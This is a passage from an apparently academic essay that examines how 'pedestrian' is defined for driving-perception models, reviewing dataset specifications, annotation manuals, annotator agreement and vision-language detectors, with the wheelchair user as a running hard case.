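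*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-Learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) proposes human performance as an outside standard. Engineers often require a detector to keep its answer when an image changes slightly, but they have to decide how much change counts as slight. Hu and colleagues take the limit from studies of how well people recognise things in altered images. If people can still recognise an object through a certain amount of blur, the detector should too.

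This gives engineers a measurable limit that doesn't come from the detector's own training data. It suits the question of what a detector should be able to see. But people may all recognise a woman in a wheelchair in a sharp photograph and still disagree about whether to call her a pedestrian, and better vision would not resolve that disagreement.

### Comparing datasets with what people write

Barzamini and Rahimi object that engineers ask for complete datasets without saying what completeness should be measured against. To find a standard outside the dataset, their framework, CADE, builds a description of a concept from books, encyclopedias and web pages, then searches the dataset for the parts of that description.

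The program first collected words that often occur within four words of "pedestrian" in Google's collection of digitised books, then added related words from two online services. After merging different forms of the same word, it had 358 terms. It looked up each term in Wikipedia, Britannica and Google, which produced 51,963 documents. Another program grouped sentences with similar meanings into 843 topics and merged the closest ones, leaving 452. The researchers then named the main groups by hand.

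To see what three driving datasets contained, the researchers ran an object detector trained on a large general collection of images. It found 81 kinds of object in CityPersons, 116 in EuroCity and 96 in Caltech. The researchers then used CADE to look for these objects among the topics. The three datasets together missed 48 per cent of the pedestrian topics, including people with walking disabilities, and 60 per cent of the topics for "car".

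That omission matters, and Barzamini and Rahimi cite an earlier inspection of a common pedestrian dataset that also found no wheelchair users. But the 48 per cent isn't a share of the kinds of pedestrian. One missing topic, which they interpret as people walking randomly, contains the words "stochastic", "Brownian", "Markov" and "diffusion". These are terms from the mathematics of random walks, not things a car's camera could photograph. Another, which they interpret as people reading while walking, contains "Pulitzer" and "novel". They also acknowledge that some topics may appear to be missing because their object detector failed to recognise something.

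Their check on the topics doesn't remove this doubt. They showed five computer science PhD students each topic with its ten main words and asked which words were relevant to it. On average, the students accepted 72 per cent of the words for pedestrians and 78 per cent for cars. But this only tests whether the words fit the topic's name. If the name mentions random walking, the mathematical words might well fit it, even if the topic doesn't describe a kind of pedestrian.

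In the companion paper *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification* (2022), Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues turned such material into short rules. They extracted "pedestrian has-a wheelchair" and "pedestrian does jaywalking" from books, and statements about what pedestrians wear, carry and ride from images. They then found 2,797 images illustrating rules missing from CityPersons and added those images to the dataset. Two kinds of detector scored higher after training on the larger dataset, and they report that choosing images this way worked better than adding them at random.

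The results support using the method to find gaps in a dataset. If its output includes "wheelchair" and the dataset has no wheelchairs, developers learn of a case they may have forgotten. DivDis could not reveal such gaps because it could only separate classes that differed somewhere in the images it had.

The rules are much less useful for deciding who belongs to the class. Under one rule, pedestrians can ride horses, bicycles, skateboards and motorcycles, because the researchers treated everyone whom their detector labelled "person", "man", "woman" or "child" as a potential pedestrian. They had already assumed a broad definition of the class that the rules were meant to help define. In both papers, they criticise a dictionary for excluding pedestrians who ride bicycles, whereas most driving datasets put cyclists in a separate class. A search of human writing will find "pedestrian" used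 in both ways.

### Requirements for the data

Engineers can place requirements on the dataset instead of defining the class. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, do this for a car approaching a crossing on a British road in daylight. They start from the rule that the car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. At 60 km/h, comfortable braking takes about 50 metres, so the detector must identify pedestrians from that distance. It must also place them within 50 centimetres of their true position and may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame in five.

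They then derive requirements for the data and group them under four headings.

| Heading | What it requires of the data, for example |
|---|---|
| relevant | images show a road from a vehicle, and pedestrians of a type that may use British crossings |
| complete | images cover a sufficient range of pedestrians, distances, weather and partly hidden figures |
| accurate | each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10 per cent too large in any dimension |
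| balanced | no relevant class or feature has too few examples |

Another requirement under "accurate" is that all pedestrians in the data "must be correctly labelled". Two reviewers can measure a box and agree that it is 12 per cent too wide, but none of these requirements would help them settle a disagreement about whether a woman in a wheelchair should have the label, because each uses the word "pedestrian" without defining it. Gauerhof and colleagues do ask developers to list the ages, sizes and poses that the data must cover, and such a list would settle the question if it included people in wheelchairs.

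Salay and Czarnecki also proposed amending ISO 26262 to require a written data specification for every learned component, with better coverage of riskier inputs. ISO/PAS 8800:2024, the international guidance on AI in road vehicles, likewise sets out a life cycle for datasets, in which developers set requirements, check the data against them and maintain the data afterwards. This restores some of the traceability that ISO 26262 expects, since an engineer can trace a gap in the data back to a requirement and a hazard. In the wheelchair case, this works only if someone has written a requirement that mentions wheelchairs.

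### A world with eight pedestrians

Developers can avoid many doubtful cases by restricting the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually complete public account of doing this for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The developers published SMIRK's code, its data and a full safety case for its learned component, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the component is safe enough. They followed AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York that begins with defining the scope of the argument and ends with testing the model inside the whole system.

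SMIRK's world is a single-lane country road between green fields, on a clear day with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic, and the car drives no faster than 70 km/h. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The simulator's catalogue provides eight human figures. Borg and colleagues also chose five basic shapes from it as objects the car shouldn't brake for. They divided the figures and shapes among three data sets.

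| Data | Human figures | Basic shapes |
|---|---|---|
| development | man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | cylinder |
| internal test | woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | sphere, cone |
| final verification | woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | cube, pyramid |

They simulated 616 scenes for each human figure, 4,928 in all, with different speeds, directions and distances. Each shape appeared in 20 scenes. The simulator recorded which pixels belonged to the figure it had drawn, so no annotator had to judge anything.

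SMIRK's learned component has to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy and miss no more than 7 per cent of those within 50 metres. False alarms must not exceed 0.1 per cent per image. The requirements cover only upright pedestrians, and Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK isn't designed for people sitting or lying on the road.

When the simulated radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the car brakes only after the image passes the checks of a "safety cage". Part of the cage is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests that an image is unlike the training data. The cage also applies a few programmed rules, for example that pedestrians don't fly.

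Borg and colleagues report that system testing supported the 93 per cent target, and they consider their evidence sufficient for the learned component in this setting. Even for such a limited setting, the safety case needed 34 separate items of evidence. They warn that using a simulator limits the value of the negative examples in particular, and that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

Restricting the world in this way closes the class. Let $W$ be the set of inputs that can occur in SMIRK's world. A rival $c'$ matters to the system only if

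$$
c'(x) \neq c(x) \quad \text{for some } x \in W.
$$

Nobody in $W$ is lying down, using a wheelchair, pushing a bicycle or out after dark. "Pedestrian", "upright person", "quedestrian" and "daywalker" therefore apply to the same things in $W$, and the developers never have to choose between them. A list of eight catalogue names fully specifies the extension of "pedestrian" in $W$, just as a list of registration numbers specifies a company's test fleet.

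The detector still has to generalise. It is developed using three adults but has to recognise a child at the end, and it must not make the car brake for the cube. But the catalogue determines the correct answer in every case.

A closed world also makes some strange classes equivalent to "pedestrian". Among the catalogue items that Borg and colleagues used, the pedestrians are exactly the things that aren't spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids or cylinders, and also exactly the things with arms. A detector that had learned either class could pass every test in $W$. On a real road, a detector that had learned the first would brake for a deer or a bus shelter, and one that had learned the second might brake for a scarecrow. These errors are a practical reason for the warning about negative examples.

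### Leaving the closed world

The safety cage is supposed to catch objects outside SMIRK's intended domain, but it measures how closely the image resembles the training data. A woman in a wheelchair and an oddly shaped box may both differ from that data. Even if the detector recognises the woman, the cage can still reject the image, and then the car won't brake.

Borg and colleagues designed SMIRK to reject unfamiliar images because it assists a human driver, who can brake if the system misses a pedestrian but can do little if it brakes suddenly for nothing. In a car without a driver, nobody would brake for a pedestrian whose image the system rejected as unfamiliar. The check would then have to trigger caution instead, and the car would stop more often for boxes.

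Gauerhof and colleagues describe the usual safeguard, in which a car outside its design domain goes into a safe mode or returns control to a driver. This works for conditions that the car or its operator can monitor, such as whether the car is exceeding 70 km/h or whether it is night. But the operator can't control who steps into the road. To hand over control because a wheelchair user is ahead, the car would have to detect that she falls outside its domain, and a detector whose training data included no wheelchair users may miss her.

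Developers can exclude such people from a specification by assumption. To keep their example simple, Gauerhof and colleagues assume that pedestrians cross only at crossings, which excludes the woman in Tempe, who was crossing elsewhere. A programmed obstacle detector, as Salay and Czarnecki recommend, could still make the car stop for her or for the wheelchair user without deciding whether either is a pedestrian. But the car would also stop for boxes, and it would still need to classify her to predict where she was going.

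## Annotation manuals and agreement among annotators

A car can stop for the woman in the wheelchair without classifying her, but an annotator who finds her in a recording has to pick a class or leave her unmarked. Annotators make thousands of such choices, with a written manual to consult and usually someone to ask. Kripke's sceptical solution relied on agreement within a community, and annotators are the community most directly involved in labelling. If their shared practice is to include people like her in the class, that practice could settle a question the examples leave open.

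### Hard cases in three datasets

*Mixed Signals* (2025), a set of lidar recordings from three vehicles and a roadside unit, has a published specification for its annotators, which defines pedestrians as "individuals traveling on foot", including people walking or running. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes a list of classes for segmentation, in which annotators classify parts of a scene instead of drawing boxes. The classes for people are "pedestrian", "bicyclist" and "motorcyclist", and Waymo's *FAQ* directs users to a separate specification for applying them. The table compares the class lists and definitions with those of nuScenes.

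| Road user | nuScenes | Waymo segmentation | Mixed Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheelchair user | own class, absent from the detection benchmark | no class of their own | no rule |
| electric scooter rider | "personal mobility", absent from the benchmark | no class of their own | "portable personal mobility vehicle" |
| person with a stroller | "stroller" is a class, absent from the benchmark | no class of their own | one "pedestrian" box around both |
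| person pushing a bicycle | no class of their own | no class of their own | no rule |

An annotator working on Mixed Signals could defend three answers for the wheelchair user. She isn't on foot, which suggests that she isn't a pedestrian, but Mixed Signals also states that humans were labelled as pedestrians. A wheelchair also fits the paper's definition of a portable personal mobility vehicle, a small, lightweight vehicle designed for personal mobility, although the examples given are electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways. A vehicle's box includes its rider, so on that reading she would be part of the vehicle.

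Some of the other rules contradict each other. The published definitions group mopeds with motorcycles and electric bikes with bicycles, while the list for annotators groups mopeds with Segways and electric bikes with motorcycles. Under one rule, annotators should leave unclear objects unlabelled, but under another they should use an "unsure" category, which isn't on the list. The rule against labelling reflections, however, is clear.

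None of the three class lists mentions mannequins, and the right answer for a mannequin may depend on why it is there. SAE International's *Active Safety Pedestrian Test Mannequin Recommendation* (2023) covers one adult and one child mannequin that should look like real pedestrians to a car's sensors, so that engineers can test warning and braking systems. A detector that outputs "no" for one of these fails the test, but the same developers may want "no" for a mannequin in a shop window.

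### Classes left out of the nuScenes benchmark

Annotators for nuScenes had seven classes whose names began with "human.pedestrian", including "wheelchair". The table gives the number of boxes in each class, according to *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card that summarises the dataset. The card's counts cover 1,166,187 of about 1.4 million boxes.

| Class used by annotators | Boxes | Class in the detection benchmark |
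|---|---|---|
| adult | 208,240 | pedestrian |
| construction worker | 9,161 | pedestrian |
| child | 2,066 | pedestrian |
| stroller | 1,072 | none |
| police officer | 727 | pedestrian |
| wheelchair | 503 | none |
| personal mobility | 395 | none |

On these counts, the threshold of 10,000 annotations that Caesar and colleagues used would alone have also removed construction workers, children and police officers. The developers kept those classes by merging them with adults, because they considered them similar enough, but they evidently didn't consider wheelchair users similar enough. The benchmark therefore depends on a judgement of similarity, as Goodman would have expected.

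Posture doesn't explain that judgement, because annotators marked 13,939 pedestrian boxes as sitting or lying down. Even if these included all 1,970 boxes for strollers, wheelchairs and personal mobility, nearly 12,000 would remain in the classes that became "pedestrian". The benchmark can therefore class someone sitting on a bench as a pedestrian, even though it has no class for someone sitting in a wheelchair.

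Leaving a case out can affect a definition by examples in two ways. If developers exempt the case from both training and scoring, the examples leave open whether it belongs to the class. In the earlier count with sixteen cases, 8,192 classes fitted the first three labels. If a wheelchair user gets no label, all 8,192 still fit, and half of them include her. But if developers delete her box, the area it marked becomes background, which counts as "no". That leaves 4,096 classes, none of which includes her. For a learner that may use only conjunctions, this "no" also eliminates "human" and leaves three conjunctions, all of which exclude the fallen man as well.

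Caesar and colleagues describe an exemption only for bicycle racks, which the scoring ignores. The team also removed the lidar points inside the racks before training one of its detectors. If wheelchair users have no such exemption, a detector that labels one of them "pedestrian" raises a false alarm, which lowers its score. In that case, the 503 deleted boxes serve as non-examples of "pedestrian". They may show only a dozen or so people, since someone who stays in view for a whole scene gets about 40 boxes. Even that few support reading the class as excluding wheelchair users, although the developers may have removed the boxes only because they were rare.

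*X World Accessibility Vision and Autonomy Meet* (2021) claims that people with disabilities were entirely absent from large-scale datasets, including those for pedestrian detection. The nuScenes counts show that this was too strong, since wheelchair users appeared in the recordings and were labelled with boxes. However, anyone who worked only with the benchmark's ten classes would not have found them.

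### Rulings on new cases

Manuals grow when annotators meet something that the existing rules don't settle. The Mixed Signals specification has a section for questions and answers. One question was about fast-moving objects, which appear in slightly different places in the data from different sensors. The answer was to fit the box to the points from one sensor, chosen in a given order of preference. The form also has a column of default answers for when the customer provides none. Kognic, a company that provides annotation tools, lets customers keep several revisions of their instructions, according to its documentation, *Annotation Instruction*.

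After a new ruling, developers have to decide what to do with old labels. Suppose annotators leave wheelchair users unmarked for six months, and the developers then rule that they are pedestrians. If the developers correct the old labels as mistakes, they treat the ruling as a clarification of what "pedestrian" meant all along, whereas if they regard the old labels as correct under the earlier rules, they treat it as a change to the class. Leaving the old labels in the training set also makes the data inconsistent, because wheelchair users are then marked in some images and unmarked in others.

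*Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) explains how a common rule for labelling people with bicycles developed. Many manuals class people who are walking or standing as pedestrians and people who are riding as riders. Someone pushing a bicycle is then a pedestrian, but a cyclist sitting on the saddle at a red light is neither walking nor riding. The rule classes anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian, including someone with one foot on a pedal and the other on the road.

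In some of the street photographs that Schwirten and colleagues reproduce, nobody can tell whether a foot is on the ground, or even whether the person is on a vehicle. A further rule could specify which class to choose when annotators can't see both legs. But Schwirten and colleagues argue that no finite set of rules could cover every imaginable case, and that a longer manual can cause errors because annotators won't remember all of it.

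The foot rule also gives odd results when applied literally. A person on a kick scooter becomes a pedestrian whenever a foot touches the road and a rider again whenever it leaves. The software in the Tempe car discarded an object's earlier positions each time its class changed, so a detector that had learned the rule perfectly would have made that car's predictions worse. A child on her father's shoulders has no foot on the ground, but an annotator will presumably still mark her as a pedestrian, because the rule is meant for people with bicycles and scooters. The annotator has to understand the rule's purpose as well as its wording to see this.

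Wittgenstein discusses written rules of this kind in §86 of the *Investigations*. He imagines a builder's assistant who receives written signs and looks them up in a table that pairs each one with a picture of a building stone. The assistant has learned to read straight across, but someone could also read the table diagonally, and a set of arrows could show which way to read it. Wittgenstein asks whether the table was incomplete without the arrows.

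The Mixed Signals specification has a similar table, which lists what each class includes. The entries for "pedestrian" are people crossing and people with strollers. The table doesn't rule out reading these as a complete list, which would exclude someone walking along the pavement, but it would be surprising if any annotator read it that way. A man standing at the kerb isn't strictly "traveling on foot", but annotators can work out that he counts, because they also have to mark each pedestrian as moving or static, and waiting is one of the examples of static.

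In §87 Wittgenstein considers someone who explains "Moses" as the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt. A listener could then ask what "Egypt" and "Israelites" mean, and eventually what "red" means. As with "two", he replies that an explanation has to prevent only the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every one we can imagine.

By this standard, a manual can be good enough without covering every case. The foot rule is good enough if annotators who used to disagree about cyclists at red lights now agree. They still need judgement to apply it, and developers need judgement to predict which misunderstandings are likely. The Mixed Signals specification is not good enough for wheelchair users, because a sensible annotator could reach any of three answers without misreading it.

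### Training without ambiguous examples

Developers can remove the examples on which annotators disagree instead of adding more rules. Schwirten and colleagues tested this on EuroCity Persons, a dataset recorded in 31 European cities. Two of the four researchers work for Quality Match, a data-quality company in Heidelberg.

They measured ambiguity using answers to the question of whether the marked object is a human being. An annotator can answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". If $n$ annotators answer and $n_?$ of them can't tell, the ambiguity is

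$$
\alpha = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n_?}{n}\right) \cdot 2\left|\frac{n_{\text{yes}}}{n - n_?} - \frac{1}{2}\right|.
$$

If nobody can tell, $\alpha$ is 1. The table shows what the formula gives for ten annotators.

| Answers | Ambiguity |
|---|---|
| 10 "yes" | 0 |
| 8 "yes", 2 "no" | 0.4 |
| 6 "yes", 2 "no", 2 "can't tell" | 0.6 |
| 6 "yes", 4 "no" | 0.8 |
| 5 "yes", 5 "no" | 1 |

EuroCity Persons has only one published label for each object, so the researchers used a model to estimate how annotators would have answered. The scores are therefore predictions of disagreement, although the researchers cite earlier work in which the model was highly accurate on this dataset.

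They trained one detector on all the data and another without the examples that had ambiguity scores of 0.65 or more. The second detector performed better overall, except on people who were largely hidden. It raised fewer false alarms but found slightly fewer pedestrians, especially hidden ones. The researchers explain that hidden people tend to have high ambiguity scores, so removing ambiguous examples also removes much of what a detector could learn about them. They recommend checking what kinds of examples a threshold would remove before applying it.

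This pattern may have another cause. If removing a box turns its place into background, training makes the detector less likely to detect anything that looks similar, which would reduce false alarms and increase misses. That trade-off is less attractive in a car than in a benchmark score. A detector should find a child half hidden behind a parked van, but her box may be among those with high ambiguity.

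The measure detects bad views, but it isn't designed to detect disagreement about the class. If ten annotators see a clear photograph of a woman in a wheelchair, they will all agree that she is a human being, and her ambiguity will be 0. The same is true of someone pushing a bicycle. The annotators could split evenly over whether either person is a pedestrian, and the score would still be 0. Schwirten and colleagues discuss such disputes at length, but to measure them they would have to ask annotators about "pedestrian" and "rider" directly.

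### Agreement among five annotators

In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues had annotators record the means of transport and other attributes of more than 90,000 people in six driving datasets, including KITTI, CityPersons and EuroCity Persons. All five annotators labelled the same sample of more than 5,000 people so that the researchers could measure agreement.

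Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement when one answer is very common. If nearly everyone in a dataset is an adult, two annotators who always answer "adult" without looking will agree nearly every time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. If $P$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$
\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}.
$$

| Attribute | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
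|---|---|---|---|
| means of transport | 94.96% | 68.78% | 83.86% |
| age (child or adult) | 94.69% | 90.90% | 41.67% |
| sex | 76.25% | 37.62% | 61.92% |
| skin tone | 73.54% | 48.13% | 48.98% |

Annotators agreed about as often on age as on means of transport, but the kappa for age is only half as high because children make up about 1 per cent of the people. We also learn little from the high agreement on age about where childhood ends. The guidelines put the limit at about 12 years, while the discussion of the results applies the same label to children under 14.

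The result for means of transport is good, but wheelchair users make up less than 1 per cent of the people, so they barely affect it. Annotators also didn't have to decide whether a wheelchair user is a pedestrian, because "wheelchair" was a separate answer. This is sensible, since it lets developers decide later whether to count wheelchair users as pedestrians, but it means the annotators' agreement can't show which choice is correct.

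The way Fernández Llorca and colleagues trained their annotators also affects what the agreement means. They showed 15 images from each dataset to all the annotators together. For each image, the annotators wrote down their answers, then compared and discussed them. They differed more at first, but reached a consensus as they went on. The researchers added the results to the guidelines, for example that seated people count as pedestrians. They also used the shared sample to find and correct annotators' individual biases before measuring the final agreement.

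This procedure is a careful way to produce consistent labels, and the final agreement figure therefore largely measures how well the training worked. If the group had decided in that session that seated people were not pedestrians, the annotators could have agreed just as often afterwards.

A simple calculation shows how much an agreement score can hide. Suppose two annotators from the teams that disagree about pushed bicycles label the same 100 people, of whom 50 are walking, 40 are riding and 10 are pushing a bicycle. The first annotator labels 60 of them "pedestrian" and the second labels 50. They agree on 90 people, and the agreement expected by chance is $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$. Kappa is therefore

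$$
\kappa = \frac{0.9 - 0.505}{1 - 0.505} \approx 0.80,
$$

which is above the 0.75 that Fleiss suggested as the threshold for excellent agreement, although the annotators disagree about every single person who is pushing a bicycle. Within either team, agreement could be perfect.

### When the majority is wrong

Even when researchers use agreement to check the quality of labels, they don't treat it as what makes a label correct. Fernández Llorca and colleagues discuss a picture in which four annotators labelled one person a pedestrian and the next a cyclist, while the fifth did the reverse. The researchers conclude that the fifth annotator mixed up the two people. The majority was right in that case, but in another picture two annotators called a car "large", one "medium" and one "small", and the fifth couldn't tell. The researchers count "large", the most common answer, as an error because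 the car appears to be small or medium.

They could overrule the most common answer because a car's size doesn't depend on what annotators think. Many disagreements about means of transport were probably also about facts that a better photograph would show, since more than two thirds of them included at least one "unknown".

Someone has to decide how to label the wheelchair user instead, and for nuScenes the developers made the final decision. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) report in *nuScenes Revisited* that Scale AI, which labelled the recordings, carried out several rounds of undocumented checks. The nuScenes team itself then checked the class of every object and looked for missing annotations in videos of each scene. A label that differed from the class the team intended was a mistake, no matter how many annotators agreed on it.

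Agreement reached without discussion would be better evidence that annotators' practice extends a class beyond its examples. Developers could show annotators the fallen man before anyone has written a rule about people lying down. If annotators trained by different companies all marked him as a pedestrian, they would be relying on a use of the word that they had learned long before they read a manual. If the same annotators disagreed about the woman in the wheelchair, their practice would not settle whether she is a pedestrian until someone made a ruling.

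## Models that bring a meaning of "pedestrian" from pretraining

An annotator who marks the fallen man as a pedestrian without consulting a rule draws on years of ordinary English. A conventional detector has no comparable exposure to the word. A vision-language model, which learns from pictures paired with text, comes closer because it is trained on many captions containing "pedestrian" before it is trained on a driving dataset. If usage extends a class beyond its labelled examples, a model that has learned that usage might extend the class in the same way.

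### Matching words to parts of an image

A basic vision-language model has two encoders, networks that convert their input into a vector, or list of numbers. The image encoder $V$ converts pictures and the text encoder $T$ converts words. Developers usually train both on captioned pictures from the web. Training adjusts the encoders so that each picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own caption, and away from those of other pictures' captions. To classify a region $r$ of a new image, the model compares it with each class name $w$ on a list:

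$$
s(r, w) = \frac{V(r) \cdot T(w)}{\|V(r)\|\,\|T(w)\|}
$$

The score is 1 if the two vectors point in exactly the same direction, and the region gets the name with the highest score. Early detectors of this kind used such a model's predictions for separate regions, as Madan, Peri and colleagues (2023) describe in *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models*. Later detectors, such as GLIP, search the whole image for whatever a phrase refers to.

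The names in the class list now affect training. Swapping "pedestrian" and "traffic cone" throughout a dataset makes no difference to how a conventional detector trains, but for a vision-language model every swapped label would conflict with what its encoders had learned from captions.

Pretraining also makes some rival classes much less likely. Web captions presumably mention pedestrians at night, and nobody writes captions about daywalkers, so the model starts with something like Goodman's entrenchment. Kripke's sceptic could still define a class that differs from "pedestrian" only in scenes that no caption describes, but a detector is unlikely to learn it.

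Captions are poorer evidence about the woman in the wheelchair. Someone who captions her photograph will probably write "woman in a wheelchair" because it is more informative than "pedestrian", even if he would agree that she is one. Training then pushes the picture's vector away from those of other captions, including any that mention pedestrians. Omitting the word can therefore act as a weak negative label, much as deleting a box from nuScenes can.

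### What a class name adds

Madan and colleagues measured how much this starting point helps on nuImages, a set of street photographs from the makers of nuScenes, labelled with 18 classes. They used mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the labelled objects and gives fewer false alarms.

The researchers first pretrained a conventional detector on LVIS, a general collection of labelled photographs. It scored 2.0 after training on five examples of each nuImages class and 2.2 after thirty. They then pretrained it on more photographs and gave it a classifier based on CLIP, a vision-language model. This version scored 15.1 with five examples and 17.2 with thirty. The two changes together raised the score far more than using six times as many examples did. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much the words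 contributed.

On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the vision-language detector GroundingDINO scored 48.3 when given only class names. The best conventional method in the comparison scored 33.1, even with 30 examples of each new class. Madan and colleagues don't find this surprising, since GroundingDINO had trained on far more data, which may have included the same kinds of object. Some of that data came from Objects365, a dataset in which annotators had drawn boxes around objects. GroundingDINO's meaning of "person" therefore comes partly from the usual kind of labelled example, in much larger numbers.

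### When a dataset uses a word differently

A model can learn ordinary usage well and still give answers that are wrong according to a dataset's labels. In nuImages, the cab of a truck is a separate object from its trailer, but a vision-language detector drew one box around the whole vehicle and labelled it "truck". Annotators must also include a cyclist in the bicycle's box, which the detector didn't do. Most English speakers would probably agree with the detector in both cases. Its answers are errors because the makers of nuImages chose other classes for their own purposes.

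Madan and colleagues compare this to a new annotator who knows English but needs to learn what a particular project means by "truck". They propose teaching the model in the same way, with a few examples and some text. The table shows how a detector called MQ-GLIP scored on nuImages with different prompts and no further training. The prompts that included examples had ten for each class.

| What the detector received | All classes | Common classes | Rare classes |
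|---|---|---|---|
| class names | 17.0 | 23.4 | 8.4 |
| example images | 14.1 | 24.4 | 3.3 |
| names and example images | 21.4 | 32.2 | 10.3 |
| names, example images and descriptions written by GPT-4o | 22.0 | 33.4 | 9.4 |

Names and example pictures worked better together than separately. For the rare classes, names alone scored more than twice as high as pictures alone, which suggests that the word usage a model learns in pretraining matters most where the examples are least familiar.

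The choice of examples mattered too. When the researchers trained another detector on five examples per class, its score for strollers was 13.1 with a random selection and 18.5 with the selection that had worked best. The better pictures showed large strollers with nothing in front of them. Pictures like these help a model recognise typical strollers, but a developer would need to include doubtful cases to show where the class ends.

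Small sets of examples also make missing boxes more misleading. Someone who collects ten examples of motorcycles may leave the cars in those images unmarked, and ordinary training would treat the cars as background. Madan and colleagues changed the loss so that it no longer counted every unmarked class as absent, which raised one detector's score from 16.1 to 17.2.

In their own experiments, they used only class names and other nouns as text. They reproduced the nuImages instructions as an illustration but didn't test whether a model could follow the rule about cabs and trailers.

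### Testing written instructions

Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) tested instructions in *Roboflow100-VL*. They assembled 100 small datasets, including X-rays, aerial photographs and factory scenes, with 564 classes in total. They chose many datasets whose class names are unclear on their own. "Block" and "set", for example, are moves in volleyball, and "button" could mean part of a shirt or part of a machine.

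For each dataset, the researchers provided ten examples per class and written instructions. GPT-4o drafted the instructions, based on the nuImages guidelines, and people corrected them. The researchers found that GPT-4o often overlooked the example pictures and relied on the class names. The pictures were there to show what each name meant in that dataset, and a model that overlooks them can fall back on the meaning it learned in pretraining.

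The table shows mean average precision over all 100 datasets. For the last column, the detectors were trained further on the ten examples per class instead of receiving them in a prompt.

| Model | Names | Instructions | Example images | Text and images | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 15.7 | – | – | – | 33.3 |
| MQ-GLIP | 12.0 | – | 6.2 | 12.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4 | 7.4 | – | 7.5 | – |
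| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 9.2 | – |
| YOLOv8m | – | – | – | – | 21.1 |

Instructions helped Qwen2.5-VL a little and apparently halved Gemini's score. But another table in the paper lists Gemini's score from names alone as 5.6, and if that figure is right, the instructions didn't lower its score. Robicheaux and colleagues suggest that developers had trained these general-purpose models to detect objects in response to rigidly worded prompts, so the models couldn't make good use of extra text. Both models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may do better. The instructions, which GPT-4o generated, may also be a poor substitute for those that developers and annotators work out over months.

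Adding pictures to names didn't help MQ-GLIP here, although the same combination had helped on nuImages. Further training on the examples worked much better than putting them in a prompt. It more than doubled GroundingDINO's score, and the new score was well above that of YOLOv8m, a detector without language pretraining. Pretraining therefore made the examples more useful, even for unfamiliar classes, but the examples were still needed.

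"Pedestrian" is an easier word for these models than most of the names in the benchmark, so the low scores don't estimate how well a model finds people on a street. They are relevant because the benchmark was designed to test a difficulty similar to the one in the wheelchair case. A developer has to tell a model that a familiar word covers different cases in this project than it usually does, and written instructions didn't do this reliably.

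### Pointing at run time

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that lets a user define a class while using it. The user types a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", or draws a box around an example, and the model outlines every matching object in the image or short video. Users can mark examples to include with positive boxes and examples to exclude with negative ones. If a user draws a positive box around one dog, for instance, the model looks for all the dogs.

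SAM 3's image and text encoders first trained on 5.4 billion pairs of pictures and text. At run time, the model combines the encoded image with the encoded phrase and boxes. It then proposes up to 200 objects and estimates whether each one, $q$, matches the phrase $w$. This estimate has two parts:

$$
P(q \text{ matches } w) = P(q \text{ matches } w \mid w \text{ is in the image}) \times P(w \text{ is in the image})
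$$

The second factor uses the whole image. Training also included phrases for things that were absent from the image but similar to something in it, such as "tabby cat" for a picture of a Siamese. These non-examples were chosen to show which differences matter. In a smaller trial, adding 30 such phrases per image raised the correlation between the model's predictions and the annotators' judgements of whether something was present from 0.44 to 0.68.

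Carion and colleagues compared phrases against example boxes on three collections of photographs, using only images that contained the object. The scores are again average precision.

| Prompt | COCO | LVIS | ODinW13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun phrase | 58.8 | 54.7 | 63.1 |
| one example box | 76.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |
| both | 78.1 | 78.4 | 81.8 |

One box helped a lot, but it came from the annotators' labels for the same image, so it also gave the model one of the answers. In another test, which simulated a user correcting mistakes, three boxes raised a combined score for presence and outlines by 21.6 points over the phrase alone. Fixing the same number of objects one at a time would have raised it by 2.0 points less. The model therefore extended at least some corrections to similar objects, as a pupil should.

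This is ostensive definition with a prepared hearer. The noun phrase helps to exclude misreadings of the box, as the word "number" does in Wittgenstein's example of the two nuts. The two teams that disagree about pushed bicycles can now express their disagreement in the model's input. Both can type "pedestrian", and then one team draws a positive box around the woman and the other draws a negative one.

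It is less clear what SAM 3 will do with the second team's prompts. Carion and colleagues warn that all prompts must agree about the category, or the model's behaviour is "undefined". Their example is a user who types "fish" and then draws boxes around tails. The teams disagree about whether "pedestrian" includes a woman pushing a bicycle. If it does, the negative box contradicts the phrase, and if it doesn't, the box only corrects a mistake.

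A longer phrase won't necessarily help either. SAM 3 handles simple noun phrases with one or two attributes, so it can't take a page from an annotation manual as its prompt. Carion and colleagues get around this limit by having a language model break a complicated request into short phrases, inspect the results and try again, but then the language model has to interpret the manual.

Example boxes also suit labelling better than driving. An annotator can draw a box around a wheelchair user in a recording and ask the model to find others like her, but there is nobody to draw the box in a moving car.

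### Phrases on which annotators disagree

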